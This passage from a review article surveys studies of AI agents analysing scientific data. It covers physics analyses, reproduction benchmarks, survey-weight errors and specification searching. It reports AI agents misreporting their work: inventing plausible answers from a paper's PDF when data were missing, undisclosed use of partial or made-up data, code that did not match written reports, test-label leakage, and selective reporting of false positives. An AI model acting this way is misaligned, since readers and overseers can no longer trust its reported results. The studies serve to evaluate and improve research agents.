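Errors of meaning would be harder to filter out than chance findings. PANGAEA-GPT fixed all five crashes in its tests without help, but it cannot detect that a dataset uses the wrong map coordinate system or that the agent converted a unit unnecessarily, because the code still runs. A person who asked about the Weddell Sea might notice if the stations appeared in the wrong place. With roaming agents, nobody has asked a question, so reviewers have to catch such errors later, from a list of findings they didn't request.

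The calibration check is the most promising part of the proposal. Like the telescopes, it makes the same comparison on every dataset, and an expert can investigate each gap. An open search for "previously unexamined" correlations has neither advantage.

### Particle physics, with one stop for a human

Physicists at MIT and CERN gave agents more independence within each analysis. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues first described the work in March 2026, in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, and updated it in June. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and analysed open data from ALEPH, a detector at a CERN collider that closed in 2000, and from CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider.

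A physicist typed a short prompt giving the goal and the location of the data. AI agents then planned the measurement, selected the collisions, estimated the uncertainties and wrote a full report, and other agents reviewed each stage. They followed the physicists' custom of blinding, hiding the part of the data that contains the answer until the method is settled. The agents first worked with simulated results and then with a random 10% of the hidden data. The run then stopped, and a person had to approve the full analysis, ask for changes or end it.

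The agents carried out six analyses this way, with no human input between the prompt and that stop. Each took roughly ten hours, including waits for usage limits to reset, on a subscription that costs about $200 a month. But the prompts contained a lot of physics. The most original result was a map of how sprays of particles split after a collision. Its prompt named the algorithm to use and described the measurement as one nobody had made before in electron–positron collisions. A colleague had also preprocessed the ALEPH data.

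Moreno and colleagues could compare nine numbers with published values, and eight fell within two standard deviations. The ninth, which describes how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays, was 3.4 standard deviations below the published value. Some of the agreement means little because the uncertainties are large. For one way in which the Higgs boson decays, the agents measured a signal strength of 1.20 ± 1.13, where 1 is the value that theory predicts and 0 means no signal. CMS had published 1.01 ± 0.41. The agents' result is consistent with the theory, but also with no signal.

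It was also not the agents' first answer, since their first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. An agent then replaced an assumption about the background with a measurement it had already made but had not used, and the result moved close to the expected value. The correction was sensible, and the shift is small compared with the uncertainty. But blinding is meant to keep analysts from making corrections after they have seen the answer, and the agent made this one after the human had given approval. Moreno and colleagues say that a human reviewer should check this kind of dependence on the background.

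The choice of model may also matter. When the team repeated the Higgs analysis with the same instructions but different models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the best estimates differed, and Fable's was below zero. All the estimates were compatible within their large uncertainties. Because the team ran each model only once, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models rather than chance variation between runs.

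As with PANGAEA, the next step is still a plan. Moreno and colleagues suggest that agents could work systematically through archives from closed experiments, whose original software few physicists can still use, and produce first results for people to evaluate. The agents would then not need a prompt for each measurement. Moreno and colleagues would still require a human decision before the full data are opened, because they think a machine should not make that judgement.

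### What a trigger needs

Automatic analysis of openly posted data still lacks a program that decides when an agent should start, but the basic engineering exists. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that analyses the records of what a company's AI agents have done. The system raises a version number whenever it collects new records, and each record keeps the number of the version in which it first appeared. An agent runs on a schedule and looks for surprising behaviour in all the records that have arrived since the last report. If there are no new records, it returns an "up-to-date" verdict and stops at once. If there is no earlier report, it starts with the past week's records.

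These reports count as triggered, because the agent investigates only when new data arrive. The agent also chooses what is worth reporting, which the telescope software cannot do. But the setting is much easier than open research, because the people who own the records asked for the reports and the findings go to their own chat channel.

Taxi's version check would need some changes for research data, because logs mostly grow, while research teams also correct what they have posted. Suppose the nurses' team discovers that one hospital entered sleep in minutes instead of hours, and uploads a corrected version with the same 2,000 nurses. A program that looks only for new rows would miss the correction, although the average has changed. The program should instead repeat the whole analysis and mark the old one as out of date. If the team only fixes a typo in the dataset's description, the date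 on the repository record may change while the data stay the same. The program can tell these cases apart by comparing checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents that change when the contents do. It should check the codebook the same way, because a new note that 99 means "no answer" can change the results as much as new data can.

For its automatic checks, Taxi also records the last version it has examined, and updates that record only when the run has finished. If a run on the nurses' data crashed halfway, a trigger with this rule would try again the next night instead of skipping the dataset for good.

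Ordinary software should probably do the download as well. Anthropic describes a test in which several research agents had to collect virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% with a retrieval tool that handles a given request the same way every time.

The trigger has to check the licence before the agent opens the files. This is simple if the record names a standard licence on an approved list. If the licence is missing or has custom terms, the program should stop and ask a person, because a missing licence is not permission and custom terms may need a lawyer or at least a careful reader. The program should also skip papers and data that automatic analyses have deposited. Otherwise the output of one run could trigger the next and start Hahnel's perpetual cycle without anyone deciding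 to.

A budget limits both the damage when something goes wrong and the number of datasets that get analyzed. At the physicists' rate of ten hours per analysis, one subscription running day and night could complete about 70 a month, at roughly $3 each. A large repository receives far more datasets than that, so someone has to write a rule for choosing among them, perhaps by subject, by quality of documentation or at random. That rule shapes the resulting literature. Each run also needs its own limit. Moreno and colleagues capped the number of review rounds so that their agents could not keep revising forever. An agent looking for a question in the nurses' answers needs a similar limit, and it should be allowed to finish without producing a paper.

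The last decision is what to release. The trigger could publish everything, send the results privately to the depositor, or hold them until someone has read them. It could also handle each type of output differently. A count of rows and missing answers could be published automatically, since mistakes in it are easy to find and fix. A claim that rotating shifts damage nurses' sleep could wait until a named person approves it, just as the physics agents waited for approval before they saw the full data.

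## How accurate are AI-run analyses?

How much an automatic pipeline should publish on its own depends on how often its results are wrong. That rate differs greatly between reproducing a known result and producing a new one. In a reproduction, an agent receives the data behind a published paper and tries to recover the paper's numbers. If the nurses' team reports that rotating shifts reduce sleep by 24 minutes, an agent that repeats the analysis should get the same figure. An agent that analyzes the nurses' data on the day it is posted has no published figure to match, and nobody can check its answer without redoing the analysis. Most measurements of accuracy therefore come from reproductions. Agents now do well at those, but a new analysis can contain errors that are hard to spot in the finished paper.

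### Running other people's code

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, collected the data and code behind 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. They ran each paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They then wrote 221 questions, such as what a coefficient was to three decimal places, or whether an effect was significant at the 5% level. Ten could not be answered because the files lacked the necessary data or code, so the correct response was "No Data".

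The team removed titles, names and other clues to each paper's identity, blocked web searches, and let two agents work without help. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every question correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
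| Questions where the agent could not get the code to work | 0% | 17.8% |

Each paper had about four questions, and a paper counted as fully correct only if every answer was right. If Claude Code's mistakes had fallen at random, about 76% of papers (0.934⁴) would have been fully correct, which is close to the actual 78%. The same calculation for Codex gives 15%, but it got 36% of papers fully correct, so its mistakes were concentrated in certain papers. Often the code in those papers would not run, for example because it needed a missing software package or pointed to a folder on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed every such problem, while Codex fixed fewer, even though the team had given it extra instructions for doing so.

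Agents might also score well by remembering the published paper. Alizadeh and colleagues checked this by asking them to identify each paper from its files, and Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for only 11% of papers. But in a second test, on 28 papers from an older benchmark, both agents answered every question correctly when titles and authors' names were visible. After the team removed the names, Claude Code answered 88.9% correctly and Codex 76.5%, so part of the perfect score probably came from recalling or looking up results.

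The successors to both models should be better at repairing broken code. But the 93.4% figure applies to papers, mostly from leading journals, whose code already worked when a careful person ran it, and ordinary deposits are messier.

### Filling gaps with the expected number

In all three runs, both agents correctly reported that the data needed for the ten unanswerable questions were missing. When Alizadeh and colleagues added a PDF of the published paper to the folder, accuracy on those questions fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex. When they also told the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results closest to the paper's, accuracy was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. In the remaining attempts, the agents made up plausible answers using numbers from the PDF.

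Alizadeh and colleagues present this as the effect of pressure to confirm a result. That explanation fits Codex, which was right in 27 of 30 attempts with the PDF alone and 18 with the pressure added. For Claude Code, having the paper was enough to lower accuracy. It was right in 19 attempts with the PDF alone and 21 with the added pressure. Ten questions are too few to rank the agents, but a change from no invented answers to roughly one in three is large.

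The pressure seemed to help on the other questions. Codex's overall accuracy rose from 65.4% with the PDF to 74.1%, and it almost never gave up on broken code. A journal that judged the instructions by overall accuracy would probably adopt them, and its checker would then be worse at reporting that a result cannot be checked.

### Writing the analysis again

In those tests, the agents mostly ran code that people had written. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had agents write the code themselves. For each of 180 studies from psychology, economics and political science, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, the paper and one claim to test, and ran it five times.

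They compared effects using Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the standard deviation of the nurses' sleep is 1.2 hours, a difference of 24 minutes gives a *d* of 0.33, and a *d* of 0.05 would be a difference of less than four minutes. The agent produced no usable effect for 11 studies. In the other 169, it reached the paper's conclusion in 80%, but its effect was within 0.05 of the published one in only 24% and within 0.20 in 50%.

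The agent was not necessarily wrong in the 76% of cases where it didn't match the published result. For some studies the original data were unavailable, so the agent used data from other researchers' repeats of the study, in which the effect may really have been different. Papers also leave many choices open, and human analysts don't match the published numbers very often either. In 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the agent came within 0.05 in 40% of cases and the people in 28%. The agent reached the original conclusion in 95% of those studies, and the people in 83%.

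This doesn't make the agent more accurate than the people, because they may have chosen their own approach, while the agent was told to test the paper's claim. The agent's effects followed the published ones (correlation 0.46) more closely than they followed the human reanalyses (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues warn that the agent may have stayed closer to the paper. They had told it to compute everything from the data, but the invented answers in Alizadeh's test give reason to suspect that a published result can still influence an agent. Removing the paper's methods section barely changed the match rate, which stayed at 24%, and the rate was 22% when the agent had only the abstract.

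In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could reproduce the findings of 20 papers that used the Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results programme (SEER). SEER has collected US cancer records since 1973, and about 25,000 publications have used it for their main analysis. The researchers split the 20 papers' findings into 2,190 small claims, such as that women with a rare breast cancer had a mean age of 63 at diagnosis. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote code to recompute each one. Its result was within 5% of the published number, or agreed with a claim made in words, for 77.4% of the claims. Another 3.5% were within 10%, and the agent failed to reproduce 420 claims (19.2%).

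A language model sorted the failures by cause, and the team reviewed its diagnoses against the saved evidence:

| Cause of failure | Claims | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Data missing or revised since the paper appeared | 251 | 59.8% |
| Agent's own error | 48 | 11.4% |
| Paper did not fully specify its analysis | 47 | 11.2% |
| Original software unavailable | 28 | 6.7% |
| Cause unclear | 26 | 6.2% |
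| Probable mistake in the grading | 20 | 4.8% |

The agent's known errors therefore affected about 2% of all the claims. But it worked from 39 data tables and 40 manuals and other documents that people had collected with advice from experts, so it did not have to determine which population figures went with which cancer records. An agent given a new data deposit might have to find such material itself.

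Liu and colleagues then tested the 579 findings that the agent had fully reproduced. Agents changed one analytical choice at a time, such as which tumours to include, and reran the analysis. For 55 findings (9.5%), at least one agent produced an alternative that an AI judge rated as a major challenge to the paper's conclusions. A medical expert on the team examined ten of the highly rated alternatives. Nine did not justify a different conclusion, because either the original choice was better or the change was minor. The other needs further study. The team takes this as a sign that the papers are robust, though the expert has not examined most of the flagged cases.

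### The case for checking published work automatically

Checking published research by hand takes a lot of work. Holtdirk and colleagues cite a project in which 507 analysts spent several years reanalysing 100 studies, and according to *PaperRepro* (2026), reproducing 110 social-science papers involved 347 researchers. The work is worth doing because mistakes are common. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites an assessment of papers in major economics and political science journals that found coding errors in a quarter of them.

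Researchers also have little reason to volunteer to check papers. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) argues that checks benefit everyone but burden the person who does them, since they take time, are hard to publish and can damage a career. A software procedure that works for one paper can be applied to hundreds or thousands. Schwartz and colleagues have already shown that this scale is practical with a run on 4,452 economics articles.

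Reproducing a published result is also a safer job for an imperfect agent than writing a new paper. The agent can compare its number with the published one, and a person can investigate if they disagree. If the agent made the mistake, that person has only lost some time. With a new result, there may be nothing to prompt anyone to check for a mistake.

Journals would still have to be careful about what they infer from a failed check. In the SEER test, missing or revised data caused five times as many failures as the agent did, and neither kind of failure is evidence that the original authors made a mistake. A successful check can also miss a mistake. If the nurses' team had mistaken the code 99 for a real age, an agent that ran the team's program would get the same wrong average and report a perfect match. An agent that wrote its own program from the codebook might catch the error. Holtdirk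 and colleagues recommend using agents to screen results and having experts make the final judgement, and the evidence supports that use well.

### Four tests on an artificial problem

Testing how well AI systems do new research requires a problem with a known answer that no model has seen in training. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) invented one for *The more you automate, the less you see*, a study published in October in the journal *PNAS*. The problem's data are rows of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines which rows to accept. For example, a row might qualify only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. An AI system had to develop a program that predicts whether to accept new rows, run experiments and write a paper.

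Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems that automate machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Machine-learning researchers normally train a program on one part of the data, use a second part (the validation data) to choose between versions, and measure the chosen version on a third part (the test data). The measurement is fair only if the test data played no part in the choice. The team looked for four pitfalls, all familiar to human researchers.

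The first was choosing easy benchmarks. The team gave each system a list of 20 datasets of known difficulty and asked it to pick four. In over 80% of its selections, Agent Laboratory picked from the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels, but favoured easier datasets once the team showed it the best previous score on each.

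To check for data leakage, the use of test data during training, the team deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest leakage. Neither system showed clear signs of having used the test answers.

A researcher can also report whichever measure of success looks best. The team supplied two equally valid measures and arranged the data so that they would disagree. It found no clear evidence that either system chose the measure with the better score, but both were unreliable. Agent Laboratory reported only the measure listed first in its instructions, even if the other gave a better score. The AI Scientist v2 often ignored both and substituted a different measure.

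The last test, on what Luo and colleagues call post hoc selection, gave the most worrying result. They prepared five versions of each project and ranked them by their training and validation results. Then they reversed the order of the test scores, so that the lowest-ranked version had the best test score. A sound system would have kept choosing the same version. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked version 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2 chose the bottom-ranked version almost half the time after the reversal.

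Selecting a program by its test score makes it look better than it is. Suppose five versions are each correct 70% of the time and each is tested on 100 examples. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 75% on average, by luck alone. In both systems, the component that ranks finished experiments has access to their test scores. Developers could fix this design fault by withholding those scores until the choice is final.

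During the leakage test, both systems also frequently used only part of the data they had received or generated artificial data, and their papers did not disclose it. Sometimes their accuracy exceeded the limit the team had calculated, because the system had tested its program on an easier or smaller dataset. The equivalent for the nurses' survey would be a paper that reports results for 2,000 nurses when the agent analysed only 500 of them or made some up. The text of such a paper could be consistent, so a reader would need the logs or code to notice.

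Both systems do machine-learning research, and the task was artificial, so these results don't give an error rate for survey or medical data. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark for computational biology, covers some of the same problems, with separate categories for agents that analyse fewer samples than the task specified and agents that write artificial or placeholder values in place of results.

### Ninety-six agent-written repositories

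Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined papers and reports that agents had already produced. They started with 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system whose agents try to improve existing AI models. In 92 cases, the report, the code or some essential data was missing, which left 96 to audit. The team checked whether each repository's code did what the report described and whether running it gave the reported numbers. AI models suggested possible mismatches, and three of the researchers verified them.

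| | Numbers reproduced | Numbers not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatch between report and code | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| At least one mismatch | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

Of the 96, 25 (26%) passed both checks. Data-to-paper did better on its easier tasks, where 80 to 90% of papers had no major errors, but the two projects measured different things, and many of the 63 failures in the second column may have had innocent causes. When the auditing software failed to reproduce a result, the cause was usually broken scripts, missing data or incomplete code. In one case, a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. The software could run only the last stage and got a score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, but this difference is not evidence about whether the original score was reported honestly.

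The 28 mismatches are harder to excuse. The most common kind, found in ten repositories, was a method that worked very differently from its description. In seven, test answers or labels had leaked into the model's development, and four left out something the report claimed to include. One report credited a technique with reducing an error measure from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. Unlike Luo and colleagues, Shen and colleagues found no invented datasets, and only one repository had results typed directly into the code.

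Reproducing the reported numbers is weak evidence that the report is accurate. The numbers reproduced in 37% of the repositories without a mismatch and in 29% of those with one, a small difference for samples of this size. Eight repositories reproduced despite a mismatch, and anyone who only re-ran their code would have found no problem.

Even the 25 successes could be badly chosen analyses, because Shen and colleagues checked whether the code supports the report, not whether the analysis was well chosen. All the repositories also come from one system, and the team could not audit almost half of the original collection.

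### Errors from not knowing the data

An agent that misreads a placeholder value can get a result that is obviously wrong or one that looks normal. Suppose a health survey records age as 999 when someone did not answer, and 5% of the entries are 999. The true mean age of the others is 50. An agent that treats 999 as an age gets

0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 999 = 97.45.

A mean age of about 97 is obviously wrong, so a person or agent that glances at the result will probably look for the cause. The nurses' survey instead codes a missing age as 99. If 5% of the nurses gave no age and the rest average 42, the same mistake produces a mean of about 45, which looks normal.

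*RADAR* (2025), a benchmark for language models, tests for such placeholders along with missing entries, impossible extremes, inconsistent formats and contradictions between columns. An agent can catch some of these from the values alone, such as a resting heart rate of 220, which is suspicious in any dataset. Catching others requires knowing a particular survey's rules.

Nixon and colleagues traced one such error through to the kind of result a paper would report. They used Next Steps, which has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32, and asked eight small AI models to prepare 102 variables from its raw files. These models can run on a researcher's own computer, which matters when personal data must stay on site. One of the weaker models, Ministral 3 14B, coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, so they no longer counted as missing. Its program ran without a warning. In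 the correct data, people who had been in paid work at 19 had incomes £38.64 lower at 32 than other people, but in the model's version their incomes were £10.60 higher.

The best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the right answer in all six comparisons the team checked. It prepared about 86% of the variables correctly, and many of its remaining errors were in how it coded missing answers. Most models could handle sex or body mass index, but none ever completed the housing tenure task correctly. Body mass index is defined the same way everywhere, but the models had to work out the survey's own categories for housing tenure from its documentation.

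### A plausible number with the wrong weights

Mistakes with survey weights are much harder to see than a mean age of 97. Many surveys include more people from small groups than a random sample would, so that there are enough to study. Each person then has a weight, which sets how much their answers count in results for the whole population. In NHANES, a large US health survey, the weights correct for people's different chances of being selected and of responding, and bring the sample into line with the census. Ignoring them can bias the results, according to *An Interpretable Single-Index Mixed-Effects Model for Non-Gaussian National Survey Data* (2025).

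Suppose 80% of all nurses work in hospitals and 20% in the community, but the nurses' team surveyed 1,000 of each. The hospital nurses average 6.4 hours of sleep and the community nurses 7.0. An agent that ignores the weights takes the average of all 2,000 answers and gets 6.7 hours. The correct calculation counts each hospital nurse as 1.6 people and each community nurse as 0.4, which gives

0.8 × 6.4 + 0.2 × 7.0 = 6.52 hours.

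The difference is about 11 minutes, almost half the size of the shift effect in the earlier example. Nothing about the 6.7-hour figure looks wrong. Every entry in the file is valid, the code runs, and another agent that repeats the analysis without weights will get the same result. To catch the mistake, a checker has to know how the team selected the nurses.

That information may be hard to find in a long manual. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Notre Dame and elsewhere, tested AI agents on 505 questions taken from official reports on 17 US national surveys, including NHANES. The agents received the raw data, along with documentation that averaged 263,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads). They had to find the right variables, population and weights before calculating anything. The best model, GPT-5, answered about 69% of the questions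 correctly. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models probably do better.

The marking was also lenient. Li and colleagues accepted any answer within 5% of the true value or within 1 unit of it, whichever range was wider, so an agent that gave 6.7 hours for the nurses would have passed. The benchmark does not test standard errors, which measure how uncertain an estimate is and need their own corrections for the survey's design. An agent can therefore score well on *LongDA* and still report the wrong p-value.

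### When a definition changes

Official datasets change over time, so the same name can refer to different records. SEER removed Detroit's registry from its April 2022 release, so researchers cannot repeat a study of the nine original registries with the standard files, which include only the other eight. Liu and colleagues had to use a supplement that still included Detroit, and they could not recover the old data for some other groups of registries.

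In the same project, an agent changed how a published study of bone cancer defined the disease. The study had selected patients using SEER's own category for bones and joints, and had found no significant improvement in deaths since the 1990s. The agent instead used a seemingly similar range of codes for the place where a tumour began. This added 3,974 records and made the improvement statistically significant. After consulting the manuals, the expert judged the agent's definition probably worse than the original because the added patients belonged to a different disease population.

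Agents can also omit records by mistake. In one case described in *DAComp* (2025), an agent left two required sources out of its plan and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, so its later calculations were missing almost a quarter of the cases. Comparing the number of records with the documentation takes seconds and would have exposed the problem.

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) tested agents on eight openly shared neuroscience datasets. In early trials, the agents often skipped this sort of check and guessed what a column meant from its name, so the researchers wrote detailed instructions telling them to compare the data with the paper and the code before starting. Claude Code and Codex then each converted every dataset to a common format three times. Every run produced usable files, and the agents got most of the individual steps right, but only 11 of the 48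 runs matched the researchers' solution on every measure. Some differences were harmless, such as recording time in seconds instead of minutes, but others would have spoiled later research. One agent averaged brain activity over such long intervals that much of the detail disappeared, and its output then scored higher than the researchers' on the final prediction task.

Zhang and Branson later tried newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, with different instructions. Performance improved in some setups, but no setup eliminated the failures. The mistakes often varied between runs of the same agent, so running an analysis several times and comparing the results would expose some of them, but it would not catch a survey weight that every run ignored.

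## How can a sound-looking analysis still produce a false finding?

An agent that reads the codebook correctly, uses the right weights and runs a suitable test can still present an effect that does not exist if it reports its results selectively. Researchers call one complete set of analytical choices (the variables, the sample, the adjustments and the statistical model) a *specification*. An agent that tries enough specifications will probably find a significant result. If shifts make no difference to the nurses' sleep, for example, it can test whether they affect back pain instead.

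### How the chances add up

A single test of an effect that does not exist has a 95% chance of correctly giving no significant result. If an agent runs 14 specifications with independent results, the chance that none is significant is 0.95 multiplied by itself 14 times, or about 49%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51.

The risk is usually lower than this with real specifications because they reuse the same people and often the same answers. If the agent adjusts the sleep comparison for children at home, it still uses the same nurses and hours of sleep, so the p-value probably won't change much. If all 14 specifications always gave the same p-value, trying them all would leave the risk at 5%. If every pair of test results had a correlation of 0.75, the risk would be about 22%.

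An agent that moves between outcomes and subgroups therefore collects false positives faster than one that tries different adjustments for a single comparison. Tests in the male and female nurses are close to independent, because a chance difference in one group doesn't make a chance difference in the other more likely. Outcomes such as sleep and back pain may be only weakly related.

Even a mild preference for good results distorts a p-value, as Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, show with a simple case. Suppose the agent will report either sleep or back pain. It looks at the p-value for sleep, *p*, and reports sleep with probability 1 − *p*, so a smaller p-value makes sleep more likely to appear in the paper. If shifts have no effect, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the agent reports sleep half the time. The chance that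 it reports sleep and *p* is also below 0.05 is 0.05 − 0.05²/2, or 0.04875. Among the papers about sleep, the share with a false positive is

0.04875 / 0.5 = 0.0975.

The agent considered only two analyses and sometimes reported the less impressive one, but it still almost doubled the error rate. Its paper would describe one correctly run test.

### Significant results from data with no effects

To test current AI agents, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an invented employment programme, each with 2,000 participants at four sites. A random half of the participants joined the programme. The data covered nine outcomes 6 and 12 months later, from earnings to psychological distress, and the programme affected none of them.

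The codebook fixed the basic statistical method but left the agent free to choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants and the adjustments. The agent was asked to report one compelling, defensible finding to motivate the team's next study. It was invited to explore, but also told to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. If one test had been fixed in advance, about 5% of the reports would have had a significant result.

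| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Significant reports that opened with no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 | 35% |

The tests were sound. When the team ran GPT-6-Luna's saved programs on fresh data with no effects, the programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as valid tests should. The false findings came from the choice of what to report. A reviewer who checked the method or reran the code on the original data would have found nothing wrong.

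Agents might produce false findings from simulated data that they would not produce from real data, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the exercise with three published experiments. They shuffled the record of who had received the treatment in studies of a workplace wellness programme and of financial information for mothers. In a survey of consumers, they added a treatment that nobody had received. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of the 102 resulting datasets.

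The range of 54% to 98% is based on the p-value of the main finding, but the reports would not always have misled a careful reader. More than half of the Claude models' significant reports opened with a warning that the finding failed, for example because it did not survive a correction for multiple testing. Excluding significant reports that gave a concrete reason for doubt in the opening lowers the totals to about 82 of 99 for GPT-6-Luna, 62 of 100 for GPT-6.1-Sol, 23 of 100 for Claude Sonnet and 18 of 97 for Claude Opus. Even the lowest is more than three times the 5% that a single planned test would give. An automatic pipeline that copied only the estimate and p-value to a public page would omit the warnings.

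### Why the agents' own corrections failed

The usual remedy for multiple testing is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.20. Holm's method is a slightly less strict version. GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models applied some correction to nearly all of their significant findings, and GPT-6-Luna did so for 58% of its own.

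Depending on the agent, the opening of the report gave a corrected figure for only 7% to 25% of significant findings. The saved programs always returned the uncorrected p-value, partly because the instructions asked for a program that would rerun the chosen test without repeating the search.

Putting the corrected number first would not have solved the problem, because the agents had no valid way to count their tests. The correction is guaranteed to work only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes every analysis that might end up in the report. The agents counted only the tests they ran. For example, an agent might see in its first table that older nurses sleep badly and then test only older nurses. With a different sample, it might have tested younger nurses instead, so those tests belong on the list even though the agent never ran them.

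Gunsilius and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset on fast-food restaurants that the economists David Card and Alan Krueger used in 1994 to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. The team asked an agent, GPT-6.1-Sol, for the most statistically compelling result it could justify. The agent found an effect on employment with a p-value of 0.027, counted 26 specifications and corrected the p-value to 0.70. When the team reran the agent on random subsets of the restaurants, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and in at least a quarter of the reruns it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Across the reruns, agents reported 129 different analyses, and correcting for 38 or more would raise the p-value to 1. The original list was therefore too short for a valid correction, but correcting for even those 26 specifications made the result statistically insignificant.

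Corrections like this also discard real effects. In 49 simulated trials where the programme did raise employment, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis each time, but in 40 trials it corrected for 18 tests and in the other nine it made no correction. The agent's own verdicts kept 30 of the 49 effects, while a correction based on how often the agent reports that analysis by chance kept 39. Two runs with nearly the same evidence could get different verdicts because only one included a correction.

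### The same data with opposite beliefs

Those agents were, in effect, looking for any significant result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether a belief about the answer could push a search in a chosen direction. It used four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

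Each agent received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, plus a short paragraph stating a belief about its question. Nobody asked the agents to p-hack or to reach a particular result. They ran on Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6. Each agent fitted ten specifications per round for ten rounds, using earlier results to decide what to try next, and then chose one of the 100 to report. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, which produced 160 reports in total.

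On the immigration question, agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions. Each group estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point, and the two groups' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. In an earlier study, 42 human teams analysed the same survey, and the estimates of those with opposing views on immigration differed by 2.8 points. The gap between the agents was 72% as large as the human gap. Beliefs also shifted the results on the other three questions.

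Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. The gap shrank to 0.8 points, and with no relationship left to find, this remaining gap must come from the agents' choices. It is less than half the gap on the real data, where the agents probably had real patterns to use or explain away.

Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so all 160 would cost roughly $270, while the human study needed dozens of research teams. A person who wants a particular answer can now afford many attempts.

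Ordinary review would have stopped few of these reports. An AI reviewer judged 137 of the 160 analyses (86%) free of major methodological errors. Miao and colleagues also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields review each analysis in a sample of 40. At least two of the three approved 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, and their average approval rate was 69%. The AI and human reviewers worked from a structured summary of the specification, so they judged whether the described analysis was defensible rather than whether the code carried it out correctly.

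The approval rates did not differ clearly between opposing beliefs. Neither side needed bad methods to get its answer. Miao and colleagues collected the specifications that agents had tried on the immigration question, and 4,392 passed review. About 71% of those gave a negative estimate and the rest gave a positive one.

### Exploration and selection

Miao and colleagues used the agents' logs to trace how the gap grew. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results. Over the next nine rounds, they tried increasingly different specifications, which the team calls exploration. Choosing one result from the 100, which the team calls selection, widened the gap further. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

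Two agents' notes, either of which a good statistician might have written, show how exploration can drift without obvious misconduct. Both agents had found a small negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as consistent evidence. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the comparison and planned to adjust for them.

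The measure of immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative results, while those that used the rate of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using arrivals. Each group was therefore more likely to use the measure that tended to support its belief.

If an agent had to publish all 100 specifications, readers could detect biased selection by checking whether it had picked an unusual one. They might still miss biased exploration, because the whole list would lean the same way. Comparing the list with lists from agents that started with other beliefs would help, and Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this comparison, the m-value.

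The effect of beliefs may already be fading. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same instructions and a corrected data file. Results with Sonnet 4.6 were much the same, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reporting significant effects that matched their beliefs. No agents using the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported such effects.

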